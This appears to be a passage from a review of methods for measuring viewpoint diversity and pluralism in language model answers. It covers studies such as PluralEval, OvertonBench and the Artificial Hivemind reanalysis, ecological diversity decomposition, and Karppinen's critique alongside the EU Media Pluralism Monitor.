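Because surveys are expensive, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes viewpoints from about 1,200 existing Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones, and uses a language model to check which groups of opinions appear in a model's answers.

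Coverage fell when the user revealed their own belief, because the models left out opposing opinions. OvertonBench can't detect this, because its questions don't mention what the user thinks. The models also became worse at judging which of two opinions was more popular. In one test on personal disputes, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2%.

One reviewer of PluralEval pointed out that its list of viewpoints is only as broad as the views of Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male. Another objected that Mundada and colleagues counted opinions that appeared in any of several answers to the same question, although a user normally sees only one answer.

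*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) examines how people combine points in Goodreads reviews of 100 books. Software grouped similar sentences into what the paper calls aspects, such as complaints about a slow plot, and then grouped reviews that combined aspects in similar proportions. The paper calls each combination a perspective. Two reviewers who both mention the plot and the ending may have different perspectives if one writes mostly about the plot and the other mostly about the ending.

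The models did much better on aspects than on perspectives. When Gemini 2.5 wrote each review in the role of a different fictional person, its reviews covered 97.9% of the aspects in the human reviews but only 33.8% of the perspectives. A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives, while no combination of model and instructions covered more than about 52%. Counting only aspects would have made Gemini look almost as varied as people. But Majer and colleagues set the number of perspectives at five per book, and a different number could change the percentages.

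Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, ask which topics gain or lose prominence during post-training, the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. They asked models from eight open families for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings and repeating each 50 times. They identified 48 topics in the answers, such as renewable energy.

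Post-training made the answers less varied. Mentions of renewable energy became much more common, while mentions of political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power became rarer. The odds that a large assistant would mention renewable energy were about 45 times those for a smaller base model. If the base model mentioned it in 20% of its answers, for example, the assistant would mention it in about 92%, or 4.6 times as often.

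A diversity index would show that the answers had narrowed, but not that technical solutions had displaced political ones. The result depends partly on the request, because Peter and colleagues asked for a one-sentence answer giving the "best" or "most promising" solution. That leaves little room for a second idea, and a model that always names the same strong solution may be answering well. The loss of political solutions would matter more if it also occurred in long answers to open questions.

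### Variety, evenness, coverage and proportionality

These studies measure four properties. Variety is how many viewpoints appear, and evenness is how equally the answers are spread among them. Coverage is the fraction of people's viewpoints that appear, and proportionality is how closely each viewpoint's share of the answers matches its share of the population.

Suppose 60% of a city's residents support a rent cap, 30% oppose it, and 10% want one only during emergencies. Each of four models gives 100 answers, and each answer takes a single position.

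| Model | Support / oppose / emergencies only (%) | Other positions | Number of positions | Effective number (entropy) | Residents' viewpoints covered | Answers that must change to match residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 30 / 10 | None | 3 | 2.45 | 3 of 3 | 0% |
| B | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | None | 3 | 3.00 | 3 of 3 | 27% |
| C | 60 / 30 / 0 | Two, with 5% each | 4 | 2.63 | 2 of 3 | 10% |
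| D | 90 / 5 / 5 | None | 3 | 1.48 | 3 of 3 | 30% |

Model C has the most positions but the lowest coverage, because two of them are held by no resident. Model B spreads its answers most evenly across positions, but it gives the emergency option more than three times its share among residents. Model D covers every viewpoint, but a user who asks once will almost certainly get the majority viewpoint.

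Hill-Shannon diversity combines variety and evenness, so Wright and colleagues' results don't measure how many of the public's viewpoints appear. OvertonBench measures this coverage within each answer, where a user would notice it. Majer and colleagues measured both coverage and proportionality, which can diverge. Gemini's reviews covered nearly every aspect, but people spread their sentences much more evenly across aspects. The average entropies correspond to about 32 equally common aspects for people and 22 for Gemini.

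### When a higher score is worse

Large studies have found no link between childhood vaccines and autism. Suppose 20% of the public nevertheless believes there is one. Model A denies the link in all of its answers, while Model B denies it in 80% and affirms it in 20%. Model B has more variety, with an effective number of 1.65 instead of 1, and its answers match the public's split exactly, but it misinforms one user in five.

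Journalists commit false balance when they give an unsupported claim the same standing as a well-supported one. Wright and colleagues' method would reward false balance in a model's answers, because it counts a false claim as much as a true one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues largely avoid this problem by choosing questions that facts alone can't settle. Their definition of a reasonable answer would not prevent false balance by itself, because it includes any answer that a large part of the population agrees with, whatever the evidence.

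An assistant can describe a false belief without endorsing it. For example, it could explain that some parents suspect a link between vaccines and autism because doctors often diagnose autism at about the age when children are vaccinated. A program that searches for the belief might count it as covered, but parents who hold it would probably say that the answer did not represent them. For a factual question, the researcher should first check whether the answer is correct, and measure variety only among claims that the evidence does not settle.

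Reasonable people disagree on the moral question of whether the state should execute murderers, so an answer that gives only one side leaves something out. But an answer with a higher score can be worse here too. OvertonBench found nine viewpoints on the death penalty. DeepSeek R1 scored higher than GPT-4.1 because its answer represented four of them and GPT-4.1's represented three. The weighted scores imply that only one participant held each of the four viewpoints in DeepSeek R1's answer. About 25 of the 61 participants held one of the three in GPT-4.1's answer.

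Someone who wants every serious position heard may still prefer DeepSeek R1's answer, but should first check that the four people held substantially different positions. If software splits one viewpoint into several small groups, an answer that satisfies all of them gets credit several times for the same viewpoint.

Variety across answers can also be a misleading measure on moral questions. A model that picks a side at random gives more varied answers than one that always presents both sides, but only the second shows each user both. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of diversity after post-training to models producing less irrelevant text and longer answers that combine information the base models had spread over several answers.

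Coverage has a similar weakness, since a model can raise it by listing every opinion it can generate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends pairing coverage with validity, a check that people support the views in the answer or regard them as defensible. PluralEval's version of this check is precision, the share of a model's opinions that also appear in the human discussion. But precision also falls when a model makes a good argument that nobody on Reddit made, so researchers who see a low score should read the unmatched opinions before dismissing them.

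### Mistakes by the models that do the counting

All of these numbers depend on software that makes mistakes. When Wright and colleagues checked claims that their software had left ungrouped, about 14% belonged in a nearby group, which inflates the measured diversity. An equal error across models would not change their ranking, but the error may favour models with a more varied style, because the software has more chances to miss a match when a model words the same claim in ten ways than when it always uses the same wording.

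Even people find the task hard. Two people who rated how well the claims in a group fitted together agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44, and a third had to settle their disagreements. Majer and colleagues found groups whose sentences shared a subject but expressed opposite opinions, such as praise and disappointment about a book's place on a recommended reading list. In a study of viewpoints, grouping opposite opinions together would hide the disagreement the researcher wants to count.

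Mundada and colleagues used a language model to match answers to opinions, and it agreed with human judgments on 80% of 100 pairs. Most of its errors were false matches between answers and opinions that shared a subject but differed in substance. Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, since they used the same matcher for all of them. However, long, vague answers produce more near-matches than precise ones, so a model that writes them could benefit more from these errors.

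Language models also have trouble with the structure of arguments. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from the debating site Kialo and from Reddit, finds that models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misread concessions. For example, "Rent caps do protect tenants, but they discourage building" argues against caps but concedes a point in their favour. A model that counts it as two viewpoints would make a one-sided answer look balanced.

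Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace their human raters. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and their ratings of other answers, and asked it to predict the next rating. The model's average error was 0.66 on a five-point scale. Using the average of the participant's other ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so the model was only slightly more accurate.

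They also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between Gemini's scores for the models and people's scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time, so each ranking still contained seven scores from people. Ranking all eight models by Gemini's scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. The main cause is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gemini placed first and people placed seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68.

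Errors like this matter more once developers act on the scores. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to present a wider range of views, with a judge model scoring their answers to OvertonBench's questions. If developers keep the versions that score best, they may select for whatever the judge overrates, such as long lists of opinions, without making more people feel represented. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking automated judges against people, particularly on viewpoints that the judge may have learned little about.

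The judge may also miss the same viewpoints as the models it judges. Llama 3.1 70B, which listed the claims for Wright and colleagues, was also one of the models they tested. If a minority argument is rare in the training data of both the judge and the tested model, the tested model may omit it and the judge may miss it when another model includes it. Researchers can check for this by having people label a sample of answers from every model and reporting the judge's errors separately for common and uncommon viewpoints.

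## Diversity within one model and across models

Counting the viewpoints in one model's answers doesn't show how many more a person would find by asking a second model. Counting them in both models' pooled answers doesn't show this either, because the total can be the same whether the variety lies within the models or between them. Ecologists face the same problem when they count the species in a forest made up of several plots, and their method for separating variety within plots from variety between plots also works for language models.

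### Splitting pooled diversity into two parts

Ecologists call the average diversity of the plots alpha diversity, the variation between plots beta diversity, and the diversity of the whole forest gamma diversity. If each model is a plot and each position on rent caps is a species, these become within-model, between-model and pooled diversity. When all three are effective numbers, they fit together by multiplication:

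pooled = within × between

A researcher who uses Hill-Shannon diversity first averages the entropies of the models' answers and converts the average into an effective number:

within = exp(Σⱼ wⱼ Hⱼ)

Here Hⱼ is the entropy of model j's answers, and wⱼ is that model's share of all the answers. The pooled number is exp(H) for all the answers together, and dividing it by the within number gives the between number. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) interprets the between number as the number of completely different plots, each as diverse as the average one, that would produce the pooled diversity.

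In the table, two models give equally many answers, and each answer either favours a rent cap or opposes it.

| Case | Model A favours the cap | Model B favours the cap | Within | Between | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models always disagree | 100% | 0% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The models lean opposite ways | 80% | 20% | 1.65 | 1.21 | 2 |
| Both models split evenly | 50% | 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The pooled number is 2 in every row. In the first row, each model always gives the same position, so both entropies are 0 and the within number is exp(0), or 1. All the variety comes from the difference between the models. In the last row, each model's entropy is ln 2, so the within number is 2 and the second model adds no variety.

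The between number can't exceed the number of models, and it reaches that maximum only if the models share no positions and have equal weight. For two models with usage weights of 90% and 10%, it can be at most 1.38.

### What a person hears in each case

Models that always disagree with each other provide external pluralism, like the conservative and socialist dailies, while models that each split their answers evenly between the two sides come closer to internal pluralism. The next table shows a person's chance of hearing both sides, assuming that the model picks a side independently each time.

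| What the person does | The models always disagree | Both models split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Asks one assistant once | 0% | 0% |
| Asks one assistant five times | 0% | 94% |
| Asks each assistant once | 100% | 50% |

Between-model diversity does not help a person who uses only one assistant, and few people ask the same question often enough to benefit from within-model diversity. An assistant that sets out both sides in every answer would serve these users better. But if a researcher labels each of those answers "balanced" and counts the labels, the within-model, between-model and pooled numbers will all be 1. To avoid this, the researcher should count the positions each answer mentions.

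The two kinds of variety also have different weaknesses. If everyone who uses Model B switches to Model A, the pooled number falls from 2 to 1 when the models always disagree, but stays at 2 when each model splits evenly between the two sides. But in the second case, the developer of Model A could remove one side from every answer by retraining a single model. Baker's argument for having many newspaper owners applies here, because a company can end variety that depends on it alone.

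### Different definitions of the between-model part

Ecologists have never agreed on one definition of beta diversity. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical study of these measures, quotes a survey saying that Robert Whittaker, who wrote about the idea in 1960, obviously had no exact definition in mind. Many proposals followed. *Individual-Level SNP Diversity and Similarity Profiles* (2019), which applies the measures to genetics, describes two main schemes, one that divides pooled diversity by within diversity, as above, and one that subtracts within diversity from pooled diversity. *How to partition diversity* (2014) adds raw and normalised versions of both within and between diversity.

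Suppose two models each give ten equally common arguments about rent caps and share none of them. Dividing the pooled number, 20, by the within number, 10, gives 2, and subtracting gives 10. If each model gave only one argument, still unshared, division would again give 2, but subtraction would give 1. Division measures how distinct the models are, while subtraction measures how many arguments a person gains by consulting all the models instead of an average one.

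Studies of language models use other definitions of diversity. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) averages the similarity between answers from different models. By that measure, two models that each favor rent caps in half their answers and oppose them in the other half are only 50% similar, even though they behave identically, because half of the pairs of answers disagree.

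*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the distance between two models' answers with the distance between one model's own answers. When both models split evenly, the two distances are equal, which correctly shows that the models don't differ.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, represent each answer as a point, average each model's points, and measure how spread out the averages are. This method can miss differences between models. Suppose Model A always takes a centrist position, while Model B alternates between left and right. If the centre lies midway between left and right, both models have the same average, so the measured difference is zero. Yet the models never take the same position, and dividing pooled diversity by within-model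 diversity gives 2, the maximum for two models.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

The *Artificial Hivemind* paper made homogenization across models widely known. Jiang and colleagues started with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used a language model to select 26,070 English requests that have many good answers. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model, with settings that allow considerable randomness. The main results cover 25 of the models.

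They then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and measured how closely the embeddings matched. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

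Some answers even shared phrases. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Rewording a request without changing its meaning did little to vary the answers. In a separate test with 42 models, answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to different wordings.

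The best-known example is a request for a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues saw just two main clusters on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings for 1,250 answers from 25 models. Answers in the larger cluster compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

They concluded that models from different companies independently converge on similar ideas, so combining several models may not produce real variety. They also tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing words that is meant to make answers more varied, but 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. They wrote that developers needed to find more general solutions in training.

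The study has limited relevance to disputed public questions. About 58% of the requests in the full collection involve creative writing, while 2.5% involve controversial questions and 2.3% involve questions about values. If a model always compares time to a river, users don't lose access to any political viewpoint. The results would matter for pluralism if the same repetition occurred on subjects such as rent caps, but a study of metaphors and slogans can't establish whether it does.

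### One dominant metaphor and a long tail

In their reanalysis, published in September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, again 50 times each. They had Claude Fable 5 read each answer and label what it compared time to, rather than relying on a map.

A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 models in the original study, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Of those answers, 90.2% contained a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% weaving. Both sets of answers have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters.

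The map was part of the problem because it reduced an embedding's hundreds of dimensions to two, which captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data. Groups that are far apart in the other dimensions can look like one group on the map.

The effective number of metaphors depends on how the researcher treats answers that list several metaphors instead of choosing one. There were 132 such answers, mostly from five of the models. The effective number is 6.23 if every metaphor in every answer counts. It falls to 1.86 if those 132 answers and one answer that contained no metaphor are excluded, and a river appears in 85.1% of the remaining answers.

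Both numbers are useful. Someone who receives a list sees several alternatives, which is a form of internal pluralism, while someone who receives a single metaphor will almost certainly get a river. The lower figure, 1.86, could suggest two similarly popular metaphors when in fact one dominates, so an effective number should be reported with the share of each metaphor.

The models therefore still don't look diverse after the correction, but it matters more for the choice of remedy. If the models could produce only two metaphors, developers would have to change the models to get a third. Since rarer metaphors already appear now and then, better instructions might bring them out more often. Schaeffer and colleagues add that we can learn little about other methods from the failure of min-p sampling, because earlier reanalyses of human ratings found no evidence that min-p increases variety.

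The topic of time was also an unusually favourable example for the original argument. Schaeffer and colleagues tested it alongside 11 other topics, including love, food and the internet. Of the 12, time had the least variety within models and the third least in the pooled answers.

Jiang and colleagues had already listed as limitations that the contrast between river and weaver might be too simple and that embeddings might miss some creative variation. They posted a revised version on 6 October 2026, after the reanalysis appeared. The revision softens the statements about the two clusters, the baseline and the need for changes in training, but does not cite the reanalysis. They do not appear to have published a separate reply.

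### Why a similarity of 0.8 needs a baseline

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on how similar the answers would be without any convergence. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to different requests, whose similarity was 0.1 to 0.2. This baseline is very easy to exceed. A tenant and a landlord who write opposing essays about rent caps will both mention rents, housing and landlords, so their essays will be far more similar to each other than an essay on rent caps is to a birthday message.

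To get a stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers from the original study that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. A language model sorted the answers by main idea for 15 requests, and software grouped them by embedding for 50 requests. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second.

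| Pairs of answers | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 20% |
| Same request, different groups (sorted by embedding) | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues, min-p sampling) | 61% |

Between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas exceed the threshold meant to indicate convergence. Answers in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so a real effect remains.

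The table allows a rough estimate of that effect's size. If the rates for pairs with different ideas also hold for the original study's pairs, and every pair that shares an idea scores above 0.8, then between 43% and 52% of the pairs must share an idea to bring the total to 61%. If some pairs that share an idea score lower, the fraction must be higher. The chance that two random answers share an idea is the HHI of the ideas, so the effective number of ideas would be at most about two. This calculation combines results from different samples, but it suggests that considerable repetition remains under the stricter baseline.

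Another of the original tests had no baseline. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request from the pool of 1,250 and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct style and ideas, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that they would come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to the figure for distinct models, but nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 answers.

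Even with a good baseline, embeddings are an imperfect measure of meaning. Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to rate pairs of answers from the original study. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, while a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence correlated at 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

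### Comparing models with people

The stricter baseline still comes from language models, so it can't show whether people would be more varied. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and many might do so if a researcher asked. A model that usually gives this answer could be reflecting human habits accurately.

Testing this has become difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Researchers can supervise participants in person, which is slow and expensive, or use texts from before chatbots became common. But older texts may be in the models' training data, and their authors rarely answered exactly the same question under the same conditions.

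Some studies do compare models with people. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a study in which Emily Wenger of Duke University gave 22 models and 102 people tests that involve coming up with many different ideas. The models' ideas were individually more original than people's, but more like one another. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models' stories with stories people had posted on a Reddit forum in response to the same kind of prompt. The models' stories were more alike than the people's, according to both human raters and three automatic methods.

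In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) make the comparison closest to political viewpoints. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times*, in which several invited writers answered the same question, such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. They gave these questions to five models from different companies. A language model identified each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, its judgments matched each of the two human annotators' judgments 93% of the time.

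Kim, Chang and colleagues chose one argument to represent each model's answers to a question, so their comparison mostly measures diversity between models. Only 3.4% of the models' arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human writers' arguments. On cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification or how customs differ between cultures.

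The human figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary people. Editors who organise a debate have good reason to invite writers who disagree, and writers who know others are contributing may look for an unusual angle. Neither influence applies to five models that each answer alone. A fairer comparison would use a sample of citizens who wrote without knowing about one another, though the gap is so large that editors' choices may not explain all of it.

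Memorization of the debates doesn't seem to explain the models' lower share of unique arguments either. In six recent debates from another magazine, *Boston Review*, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' arguments. Most of these debates were too new for three of the models to have seen in training.

Pooling essays across questions can also hide agreement. On questions with two clear sides, 56% of the models' essays supported the proposal, 34% opposed it and 10% were neutral. The human shares were 50%, 43% and 7%. The effective number of stances across all the debates is about 2.5 for both groups. But the models' shares could be the same even if every model took the same stance on each question, supporting some proposals and opposing others. Researchers should therefore calculate diversity separately for each question, as with cited outlets.

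In a further test, Kim, Chang and colleagues gave the models a human writer's main argument, tone and a short biography, and compared the supporting reasons they produced. When five models imitated the same writer, 6.8% of the reasons were unique. When one model imitated different writers who shared a main argument, 18.4% were unique, compared with 41.0% for the human writers. In these 16 debates, describing different people to the same model produced more varied reasons than giving the same description to different companies' models.

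### When a better score doesn't mean more ideas

If instructions can bring out rarer answers, the simplest remedy is to ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the metaphor request. In one, they told the model to be a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to work out what most language models would write and then choose something else. They measured the results by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings spread.

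With the poet wording, effective rank rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within models and from 43.7 to 120.2 in the pooled answers. The change in diversity between models depends on how it is measured. The spread of the models' average embeddings rose by 26%, and the ratio of pooled to within-model effective rank rose by about 66%, but by Rao's quadratic entropy the models' averages did not move further apart.

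The number of ideas rose much less clearly. A language model labelled the main idea in each answer, and the effective number of ideas went from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet wording. Across 12 topics, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. An embedding also reflects vocabulary and sentence structure, so a score based on embeddings can rise when a model expresses the same idea in different words. For example, "time is a river" and "the hours run downhill to a sea that keeps no receipts" can have very different embeddings, although both compare time to flowing water.

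The new wordings may still have added ideas. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers may contain new ideas, and others may be too obscure to contain a clear idea. People would have to read them to find out. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not test whether the answers were good.

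Hatzel was less successful with stories. Neither telling the models what to avoid nor increasing the randomness of their word choices made the stories much less similar. The result may differ partly because people rated the plots without using embeddings, but writing a story is also a very different task from writing a metaphor.

Kim, Chang and colleagues checked whether extra variety included the arguments that people make. They told each model to write a set of essays with arguments as different as possible. The share of main arguments that were unique within a set ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, compared with 65.3% for humans. Yet Gemini's essays covered only 55% of the distinct arguments in the human essays. No other model covered more, and Claude covered the least, at 50%.

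Pooling all five models raised this coverage to 73.9%. Together they covered 98.1% of the arguments made by several people, but only 67.8% of those made by a single person. Consulting models from more companies therefore helped, but it helped least with unusual arguments, which a person would be least likely to meet elsewhere.

Between 40% and 52% of each model's arguments matched nothing in the human essays. Some may be good arguments that the few invited writers had no room for. In the cleanliness debate, for example, one model argued that sterilization isolates people, an argument no human writer made. A high rate of unique arguments doesn't show whether they are worth hearing or were included only to make the set look varied.

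### Newer models repeat themselves more

Qiu and colleagues studied five families of freely downloadable models, testing one model per family each year from 2024 to 2026. They gave every model the same 279 requests at least 30 times each and compared the answers on 25 measures, including meaning, vocabulary, length, use of lists, and opening and closing phrases.

Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. In terms of the rent example, the models moved away from both splitting evenly and towards each having its own fixed answer. Someone who relies on one assistant therefore sees less variety, while someone who uses several may see as much as before.

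However, the differences between models were often in presentation. The largest increase in difference was in how they ended their answers, while their use of lists became more similar. The results on meaning conflict. The distance between different models' answers fell by 10% when measured with embeddings but rose by 9.6% when Qiu and colleagues matched sentences. The sentence method agreed better with human raters, so the increase is somewhat more credible, but neither method identifies which side an answer takes.

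Wright and colleagues, by contrast, found that newer models produced a wider range of factual claims. This may be compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding, because Wright and colleagues varied the request 200 ways, while Qiu and colleagues repeated the same wording. A newer model could draw on more information and respond more closely to what the user asks, yet give nearly the same answer each time a request is repeated. Most of the variety in its answers would then depend on users asking different questions.

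Qiu and colleagues also examined two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. The average embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after preference tuning, then to 0.164 after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Sentence matching also showed their outputs becoming more alike in meaning. This supports the suspicion that preference tuning makes separately developed models converge, although two models are too few to show how general this is.

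The automatic evaluators that score answers may be part of the reason. Kim, Chang and colleagues had six of them compare essays that made a common argument with essays that made a unique one. All six favoured the common arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates, although one result for human essays was not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues found that such evaluators' scores matched human ratings less closely when people disagreed about an answer or considered several answers equally good. A developer who trains a model to score well with these evaluators could therefore unintentionally lose good but less common answers.

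## Which idea of pluralism a metric serves

People want variety for different reasons, so even an exact count of the positions in assistants' answers would not show whether the answers are plural enough. Kari Karppinen, a media scholar at the University of Helsinki, has argued since 2006 that measurement can't settle disagreements about those reasons and may hide them.

### Why Karppinen rejects a neutral yardstick

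Karppinen treats pluralism as an "essentially contested concept". People can understand the word and still disagree about what it requires, because they disagree about what the media are for. Karppinen illustrates this with four standards from the communication scholar Denis McQuail. Reflection requires the media to mirror the proportions of opinions and groups in society. Equality requires that every viewpoint get the same access, however few people hold it. Choice concerns how many options each consumer has, and openness means valuing new ideas and voices for their own sake.

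In the city where 60% of residents support a rent cap, 30% oppose it and 10% want one only in emergencies, the best model under reflection splits its answers in the same proportions, while the best under equality gives each position a third. Under choice, it might be enough that residents can get each position from at least one assistant, even if they rarely do. Someone who values openness would welcome a proposal no resident has thought of, such as letting tenants buy shares in their building.

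Meeting one standard can also make another harder to meet. If only 10% of residents want an emergency cap because the local newspapers have never discussed it, a model that mirrors opinion helps to keep the idea obscure. Karppinen similarly argues that when journalism reflects opinions in proportion to their support, it tends to reinforce the status quo.

Every indicator is based on one version of the ideal of pluralism, so a researcher who picks a formula because it is standard is still picking an ideal. A count of outlets measures choice. Squaring each owner's share makes sense for someone who fears concentrated power. Viewpoint coverage scores fit the ideal of equality if every group of people counts the same, and come closer to the ideal of reflection if larger groups count for more.

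The last premise is that measurement can turn a political question into a technical one. Karppinen (2006) argues in *Media Diversity and the Politics of Criteria* that research that treats diversity as measurable draws attention away from political questions and towards narrower, technocratic and market-driven definitions. This shift also has political effects, because whoever sets the definition decides which complaints are treated as valid.

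The main example in Karppinen (2023), *Problem Definitions in European Policy Debates on Media Pluralism and Online Platforms*, is European policy, where two ideas of media pluralism competed for decades. The European Commission mostly favoured one that emphasised competition and consumer choice, while the European Parliament and the Council of Europe paid more attention to democracy and culture. The EU had little power over media policy apart from competition law. According to Karppinen, one response was to pursue the "ostensibly uncontroversial" aim of measuring pluralism better instead of harmonising regulation. The 2009 study that designed the EU's measuring tool promised "a more objective basis for the often heated political and economic arguments".

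Karppinen concludes that pluralism can't provide a neutral standard, and that researchers should ask who has the power to be heard. Karppinen admits that this question doesn't provide a neutral standard either, because people also disagree about what a fair distribution of that power would be.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is a claim about how institutions behave, and the regulatory record only partly supports it.

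### Regulators still have to decide

A regulator who must approve or block a merger has to decide what pluralism means. Craufurd Smith and Tambini describe the resulting tension in British policy. Courts need definitions they can apply, which favours narrow quantitative measures, but people who start from the purposes of pluralism find such measures inadequate. They write that the search for narrow, "objective" metrics has not succeeded. A minister who weighs each case individually, without a metric, still makes a value judgement based on some idea of pluralism, and may never have to say which.

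Explicit criteria are at least easier to challenge. The FCC had published its formula, so opponents could show that it gave a college television station more weight than the New York Times Company. Arguing over the formula in court also exposed a political disagreement that the word "diversity" had concealed, about whether the FCC should care about the sources people can find or the ones they use.

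This answers Karppinen only in part, because the judges left the choice between the two ideas to the FCC, and courts never review most indices. A researcher who publishes an index for assistants can partly make up for the lack of review by stating which idea it serves and showing how the result changes under another. Similarly, Just concluded that explicit norms should guide communications policy and that indices should play a supporting role.

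### How the Media Pluralism Monitor produces a percentage

Another way to avoid favouring one idea is to measure many things and combine them. The *Media Pluralism Monitor* does this for the 27 EU countries and four candidates for membership. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom at the European University Institute runs the project, and the EU co-funds it. The Monitor has about 200 questions, called variables, grouped into 20 indicators and four areas. The areas are fundamental protection, which includes freedom of expression and the safety of journalists; market plurality, which includes ownership and finances; political independence; and social inclusiveness, which covers access to the media for groups such as minorities.

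The Monitor estimates risks to pluralism rather than measuring pluralism directly. Brogi (2020) writes in *The Media pluralism monitor* that the Monitor builds on the different national and European traditions without favoring any one notion of pluralism.

A team in each country answers the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Questionnaire MPM2026* (2026), and each answer scores 0 for low risk, 0.5 for medium risk or 1 for high risk. One question is about the European Convention on Human Rights. The risk is low if the country ratified the convention without significant reservations about freedom of expression, medium if its reservations "may affect" that freedom, and high if they "clearly affect" it.

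As Brogi explains, the centre then averages the scores within each type of question, such as legal or economic, and averages those averages. Suppose three legal questions score 0 and one economic question scores 1. A simple average would give a risk of 25%, but the two-step average gives 50%. This prevents many good laws from obscuring problems in the market. It also means that a question's weight depends on how many others of the same type the centre asks.

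The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Romania 2026*, *Bulgaria 2026* and *France 2026* give these risk scores, in percent:

| Country | Fundamental protection | Market plurality | Political independence | Social inclusiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 45 | 89 | 58 | 63 | 64 |
| Bulgaria | 54 | 79 | 54 | 69 | 64 |
| France | 40 | 71 | 39 | 34 | 46 |

Each overall score is the simple average of the four area scores. A score of 64% does not mean a 64% chance that anything will happen.

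Romania and Bulgaria have the same overall risk score but different problems. If market plurality counted for half of the total and the other areas shared the rest equally, Romania would score 72.2% and Bulgaria 69.0%. If social inclusiveness counted for half instead, Bulgaria would have the higher risk, at 65.7% compared with Romania's 63.5%. Weighting the areas equally is therefore a judgement about how much ownership matters relative to, for example, access for minorities.

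Averaging also lets a low risk in one area offset a high risk in another. France's overall risk is "medium-low" although its market plurality risk is 71%. Its low risk for social inclusiveness would not reassure someone who worries about dominant owners. Combining every idea of pluralism in one score therefore still requires choosing between them, because the formula sets how much of one can make up for a lack of another.

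### Criticism of the coding, and the 2026 results

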